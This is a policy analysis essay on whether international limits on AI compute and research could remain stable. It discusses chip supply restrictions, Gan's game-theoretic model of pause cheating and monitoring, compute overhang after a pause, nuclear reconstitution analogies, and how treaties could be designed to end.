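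One objection to *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* is that some research steps take a fixed time. If an experiment takes a week, more chips won't make it finish sooner. Similarly, a rebuild can't take less time than its preparation. A year of progress in one day therefore seems implausible, but a rebuild could still be much faster than it would be with today's chips.

To prevent this, Plan A relies on a threat to destroy chips. The United States would keep almost all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would keep its own in Canada. The chips would also stop working without regular permission from the other country. If either country broke the deal, the other would withdraw permission and destroy the violator's data centres.

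Davidson doubts this would work. The side that cheated might copy its new weights and methods elsewhere before anyone noticed. The other side would then have to decide whether to destroy the cheater's chips, knowing it would lose its own in return, and might prefer to join the race. If it attacked, it would also have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, which by then would make up much of the economy.

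Still, Davidson is sympathetic to Plan A overall. If a race to superintelligence would almost certainly end in disaster, speeding it up adds little risk. The added chips would increase the risk much more if AI would otherwise have advanced gradually and fairly safely.

### Limiting the supply of chips

Davidson leans towards limiting chips and letting capability rise slowly through better methods. In the formula, this keeps K roughly constant while C falls. States could add chips later if this proved too restrictive, but would find it very hard to destroy valuable data centres they had already built.

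An advocate in the AI Futures Project discussion calls a similar design Plan A*, and thinks that heavy restrictions on chip supply would gain 15 to 30 years in many possible futures. The comment includes no calculation, but the estimate can be checked with the formula. Suppose, for illustration, that building superintelligence with today's methods would take 10,000 times as much compute as any state could assemble. At g = 3, better methods would close that gap in about eight years. For the gap to last 15 years, g would have to be about 1.85, and for it to last 30 years, about 1.36.

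Rates that low are plausible if a chip shortage also limits experiments, and they fall within the range measured for training runs that stayed the same size. But the design leaves researchers free to improve data and post-training, which may depend less on large experiments. The estimate therefore looks optimistic unless progress slows considerably from recent rates.

Chips are easier to regulate than ideas, and the AI Futures Project says that limiting compute would be more enforceable than its own version of Plan A. The main weakness of limiting compute is that better methods would leak to covert projects and make their chips more useful. Davidson suggests tighter security and a preference for methods that work only at large scale. States could also design software and legal chips to suit each other, so that stolen software would run badly on other hardware.

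A more drastic version would dismantle the chip supply chain by destroying many existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines those factories need, and by dispersing the engineers. Its proponent expects that rebuilding the supply chain and training frontier AI again would take 10 to 20 years, during which states could revive the agreement. This is close to Scher and colleagues' estimate of a decade or more.

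China's attempt to build an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns on advanced chips, gives some support to these estimates. Another participant in the discussion dates the effort to about 2019 and cites reports that a team with former engineers from ASML, the only company that makes these machines, finished a prototype in 2025. The government aimed to produce working chips with it in 2028. On that schedule, this one part of the supply chain would take about nine years, although a state that had kept detailed designs and experienced staff might rebuild faster.

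The AI Futures Project says this version could be as good as Plan A or better, but worries that it would make hidden chips more valuable. A secret stock of 100,000 chips would be insignificant in Plan A, where legal data centres have hundreds of millions, but it might be the largest in the world if other states had destroyed theirs. A covert project could spend years improving its methods and get close to automating AI research while negotiations over a legal restart dragged on.

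The proponent replied that a covert project would struggle to replace its chips, most of which would probably wear out after about five years of use. The project would also have to build factories and robots to turn its lead into military power, unless its AI was powerful enough to act without an industrial base. Other states would probably notice the factories and robots, especially in a world with little other advanced computing.

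## Whether deep limits undermine themselves

In Plan A, every year of added chips would make a collapse of the deal more dangerous. A similar worry applies to deep limits in general, because methods and chips may keep improving while states hold AI back. The argument has five steps:

1. While limits last, better methods and more chips make it quicker to train a banned model.
2. Lost skill and outdated files do not slow a rebuild enough to cancel this.
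3. The faster one state can rebuild, the less time others have to respond when it breaks the agreement.
4. With less time to respond, states gain more from cheating and have more reason to leave first if they suspect a rival.
5. An agreement therefore becomes less stable the longer it lasts and the further it holds AI below what states could build.

If a freeze on chips and a research ban both worked perfectly, a rebuild would need as much computing time in year ten as in year one. But Barnett rates algorithmic progress, which would continue if the research ban failed, as almost impossible to reverse, whereas states could recover from a failure of chip monitoring. A partly successful research ban would still gain time. At g = 1.3, the compute needed for a banned model halves in about two years and eight months, compared with under eight months at g = 3.

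Forgetting could also slow a rebuild. In the earlier example with 100,000 chips, 30 days of extra preparation for each year of limits eventually outweighed the savings from better methods. But the states that have to respond forget too. If a cheater needs two extra months to reassemble a team and its rival needs two more to restart its own programme, the rival gains no time. Forgetting helps more if the rival would respond with sanctions or strikes, which don't require a practised AI team.

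Faster rebuilding gives other states less time to stop a cheater, but it doesn't lengthen the cheater's head start over a rival that responds by rebuilding too. Suppose rebuilding takes either state 12 months and others detect the cheater after three. They have nine months to stop it, and a rival that starts its own rebuild on detection finishes three months behind. If rebuilding takes only four months and detection still takes three, they have one month to stop the cheater, but the rival still finishes three months behind. Those three months may be worth more, however, once chips and methods have improved.

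Governments also seem unlikely to want to cheat. If they signed because they feared a catastrophe, a secret project would endanger them too. But the same fear could make a rival reluctant to restart its own programme in response, and a cheater might count on that.

At first, how low a cap is matters less than how long it lasts. On the first day, a violator has the same chips and the same existing models to surpass whether the cap is 10^24 or 10^26 FLOP, so surpassing them takes equally long. Over time, developers can build better legal models under the looser cap, so a violator has less to gain by breaking it.

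### Gan's model of a pause

Gan quantifies the link between response time and cheating. In his main example, the leading country's AI can already automate machine-learning engineering, and a second country, the follower, is six months behind. They agree to pause work on making their AI more capable for 36 months while continuing safety research. The follower might secretly resume that work. The leader's response window is the time it has to discover this and restart before the follower catches up.

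Catching up takes longer than six months because most of the follower's progress comes from methods that spread from the leader. This diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows. In a simplified version of the model, the catch-up time is

T* = ln(1 + u)/δ

Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research, measured when the leader stops. If u is 3.9, catching up takes twice as long as the original lag. The full model gives 12 months at the start of the pause.

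The window then shrinks even though neither country's AI improves. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times the compute makes research twice as fast. A secret project that starts a year into the pause can therefore do its own research twice as fast. The catch-up time falls to 8.6 months if the project starts after one year and 5.7 months if it starts after two.

Gan assigns a value to each outcome to work out whether a country gains by cheating. A country gets 3.2 if it advances secretly and its rival fails to respond in time, 2.5 if both keep the pause, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it stays paused while its rival advances. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both race.

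Monitoring changes this by making discovery possible. Let m be the average number of times a month that inspectors would expose a secret project, and w the response window in months. The chance that they miss it for the whole window is e^(−mw). If they find it in time, the rival restarts and the cheater gets only the value of a race. Cheating doesn't pay if

3.2e^(−mw) + 1.0(1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

This simplifies to mw ≥ ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. A 12-month window requires 0.032 findings a month, and a six-month window requires twice as many.

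Monitoring that produces m findings a month costs each country 27m. Keeping the pause is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will pay for more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056, findings a month. At that rate, the window must be at least 6.89 months to deter cheating. The follower's catch-up time falls below this at month 18.9. Enough monitoring could still deter cheating after that, but it would cost each country more than it gains from the agreement, so both would refuse to pay.

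Deterrence in this model also leaves a lot of risk. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would have a 68 percent chance of not being discovered in time. By the same formula, cutting that chance to 10 percent would take 0.19 findings a month at the start, more than three times what either country would pay for.

The last workable date moves a good deal when the assumptions change:

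| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes the leader two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower has the leader's compute and relies only on its own research | Never |
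| Equal compute and capability, 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Equal compute and capability, six-month lead is decisive | Never |

Gan's simulation suggests that matched safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe under cooperation by about a third, which raises the value of keeping the pause from 2.5 to 2.6. The countries then have less reason to cheat and will pay more for monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is enough. Halving the cost of monitoring reduces the required window to 3.45 months. The pause does not fail at month 31.8, because by then a cheater could no longer catch up before the scheduled restart.

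A follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An agreement between the two could start only if monitoring were cheaper, for instance half the cost. If they also have equally capable AI, any secret progress puts the cheater ahead immediately. The outcome then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive, which Gan measures in months of full-speed progress from the start of the pause.

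The main example may be too optimistic, because its follower does only as much research of its own as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would support. A rival with a stronger research programme would leave a shorter window.

### Assumptions behind the dates

Gan describes the example as illustrative and says the dates are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. Its main inputs are:

| Input | Value | Basis |
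|---|---|---|
| Full-speed progress from automated engineering to AI that surpasses top human scientists | 18 months | AI Futures Project's judgement |
| Follower's lag | 6 months | AI Futures Project's judgement |
| Catch-up time if the leader stops | 12 months | AI Futures Project's judgement |
| Growth in compute | Doubles every 6 months | Assumed |
| Value of survival and of strategic control | 1 and 4 | Assumed |
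| Each country's share of control after a race | Half | Assumed |
| Chance of catastrophe if neither, one or both advance | 10%, 20%, 40% | Assumed |
| Cost of developing AI and of pausing | 0.8 and 0.2 | Assumed |
| Cost of monitoring | 27 for each monthly finding | Assumed |
| Follower's time to respond if the leader cheats | 12 months throughout | Assumed |
| Time needed to restart | None | Assumed |

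Gan says no evidence guides the values for survival and control. Doubling the length of full-speed progress to 36 months moves the last date only to month 19.1. The risk of catastrophe matters much more. The simulation gives an 80 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race from the start. If governments believed that figure, the leader would rather stay paused than answer a violation, so its threat to restart would not be credible for the first 6.1 months. Cooperation could then hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

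Another assumption is that the follower gains something valuable just by overtaking the paused leader. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts at month 36 and still reaches the final level first, at month 39.6. This kind of cheating doesn't benefit the follower if only the final level matters, but it might if a temporary lead is enough to do lasting damage or force concessions.

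### How falling training costs would change the result

In Gan's model, the window shrinks because compute grows. The model has no separate term for better training methods discovered during the pause, but these would also shrink the window. Halving the compute a training run needs saves as much time as doubling the speed of the chips.

By month 18.9, compute in the example has grown about ninefold. If the countries held their compute fixed and only methods improved, the same gain would take about two years at g = 3 and more than eight at g = 1.3. If compute grew as Gan assumes and methods also improved threefold a year, the combined gain would be twelvefold a year, or a doubling every 3.3 months. That is close to the three-month doubling that brings the last date forward to month 10.9.

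These conversions are rough, because the model describes continuous research and already counts some spread of methods as diffusion. They still suggest that an agreement that freezes chips but not research would slow algorithmic progress without stopping it.

### When the ability to rebuild deters cheating

Some nuclear strategists have argued that an ability to rebuild weapons quickly could make disarmament more stable. *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, by the former American arms control official Ford (2010), traces the idea to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946, which proposed putting nuclear facilities under an international authority. Because the authority could not have defended its plants against their host countries, the report proposed spreading them among the major powers. If one country seized the plants on its territory, others could then seize the plants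 on theirs and keep up.

Jonathan Schell, an advocate of disarmament, developed the idea in 1984. Countries would abolish their weapons but keep an agreed level of readiness to make new ones, so that "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint". A country that rearmed would gain little, because its rivals would soon rearm too.

The economist Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, also considered this kind of deterrence, in which former nuclear powers could make it known that they would promptly match any sign of rearmament. The threat to restart works the same way in Gan's model, where it reduces a cheater's payoff from 3.2 to 1.0. A fast restart by the other side therefore makes the agreement more stable, and a two-month delay in restarting makes it fail eight months sooner.

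But Schelling thought that a world of countries ready to rebuild nuclear weapons would be dangerous. Each would keep "hair-trigger mobilization plans" and prepare to attack its rivals' nuclear facilities. In a crisis, the first country to finish a few weapons could use them to stop the others from finishing, so every country would want to start early. Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation* (2026) reproduces a passage in which Schelling compares this kind of pressure to 1914, when European armies had mobilisation plans that were hard and dangerous to stop once begun.

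A reply from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that Schelling exaggerated the danger, because disarmed countries would be much less likely to rebuild for an advantage in a crisis, and less alarmed if a rival did. A more cautious proposal from Brookings (2012) called for an abolition treaty to include clear rules on how major powers could rearm after a violation. Such rules might help other countries distinguish a response to a violation from a new attempt to get ahead.

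For AI, the effect of fast rebuilding depends largely on whether the first state to finish could stop its rivals from catching up. If it couldn't, a head start of a few weeks would bring little advantage, and the prospect of a quick response should deter cheating. If it could use its lead to disable their data centres, or if its AI could speed up further research enough to keep them behind, fast rebuilding would encourage each side to move first. Gan's model allows for this kind of fear, because even when monitoring is adequate, a country that expects its rival to advance does better by advancing too, so a race remains possible.

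### Whether a pause only stores up a later jump

Critics of a pause say that once the limits end, the overhang of unused chips and methods would let developers make up the lost progress very quickly. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* compares two simple models. In one, developers return to the level they would have reached without a pause. In the other, they resume progress at the old rate, so the pause delays every later advance by its full length.

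Suppose AI would reach a dangerous level in three years without limits, and a pause stops progress for the first two. If progress then resumes at its previous pace, AI reaches that level in year five. If developers catch up as soon as the pause ends, AI still reaches it in year three, so the pause does not delay it. Even with full catch-up, a level that was one year away would arrive in year two, a year late.

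AI Impacts expects the actual outcome to fall somewhere between the models. A very large training run goes better if the team has recently completed a slightly smaller one. AI progress also brings in revenue, investment, skilled staff and better research tools, some of which developers would miss during a pause. But the earlier forecast that a six-week delay at Anthropic would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days implies nearly full catch-up, although the company's other research continued.

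In Gan's simulation, the overhang is large but offsets only part of the pause. Without a pause, the leader reaches the final level at month 18. With a 36-month pause, it gets there at month 39.6, making 18 months' worth of progress in under four months after the pause ends. The pause therefore delays the final level by about 22 months, or 60 percent of the pause's length.

The delay could be worthwhile even if faster progress follows, as long as researchers use it well. In the same simulation, a 12-month pause by both countries cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 27 percent, and a 24-month pause cuts it to 7 percent, because safety research continues. These figures assume that the danger ends when the first country reaches the final level. If the follower's AI remains dangerous until the follower also reaches that level, the chance of catastrophe is 79 percent after a 24-month pause,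 compared with 99 percent in a race.

AI Impacts points out that an overhang produces a jump only if developers can evade the limits or governments lift them suddenly. It suggests raising the cap gradually, or allowing larger training runs that pass safety tests. A jump would leave too little time for safety research that depends on studying nearly dangerous models, because developers would pass through those levels quickly. A gradual increase would leave more time for this research and reduce what a violator could gain.

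### Ending an agreement before it fails

An agreement that can't last forever may still last long enough to achieve its purpose. Finke distinguishes between ending an agreement because it has achieved its purpose and leaving it before then, and argues that states should design the agreement to make the first outcome more likely.

Past treaties offer little help with this. None of the major weapons and environmental agreements that Finke surveyed specified conditions for ending the whole treaty because it had met its goal. They mostly set rules for states that wanted to leave early. For example, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 had no expiry date, but the United States withdrew in 2002. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships that countries had not yet built, ended after several parties violated it and Japan gave notice.

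A fixed end date for the limits is easy to verify but may arrive before AI is safe. Ending them when experts judge that the risks have fallen enough would serve their purpose better, though governments might dispute that judgement. The absence of AI accidents would be weak evidence that the limits could safely end, because limited models could be safe while more powerful ones were not. Someone who wanted the limits to continue could also cause an accident deliberately.

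Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. The conditions would cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it.

Five years is well beyond the last workable date in every variation of Gan's example, so a term that long would probably need limits on chips, much cheaper monitoring, or inspection standards that tighten as the response window shrinks. If the simulation is roughly right, a shorter pause for a defined programme of safety research could achieve much of its purpose within 18 months. The MIRI draft might have to last for decades, so states would have to almost stop the response window from shrinking, rather than just slow it.

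States might not notice when their agreement becomes unsafe. During a pause, the visible gap between two countries' AI stays the same while their ability to rebuild grows, and Barnett warns that there may be no clear sign before a point of no return. Regular reviews could instead track the stock of chips and how much compute it takes to match an old model with the best known methods. But Gan's model treats each review separately, so it can't show whether countries that expected the agreement to fail on a certain date would start cheating before then.
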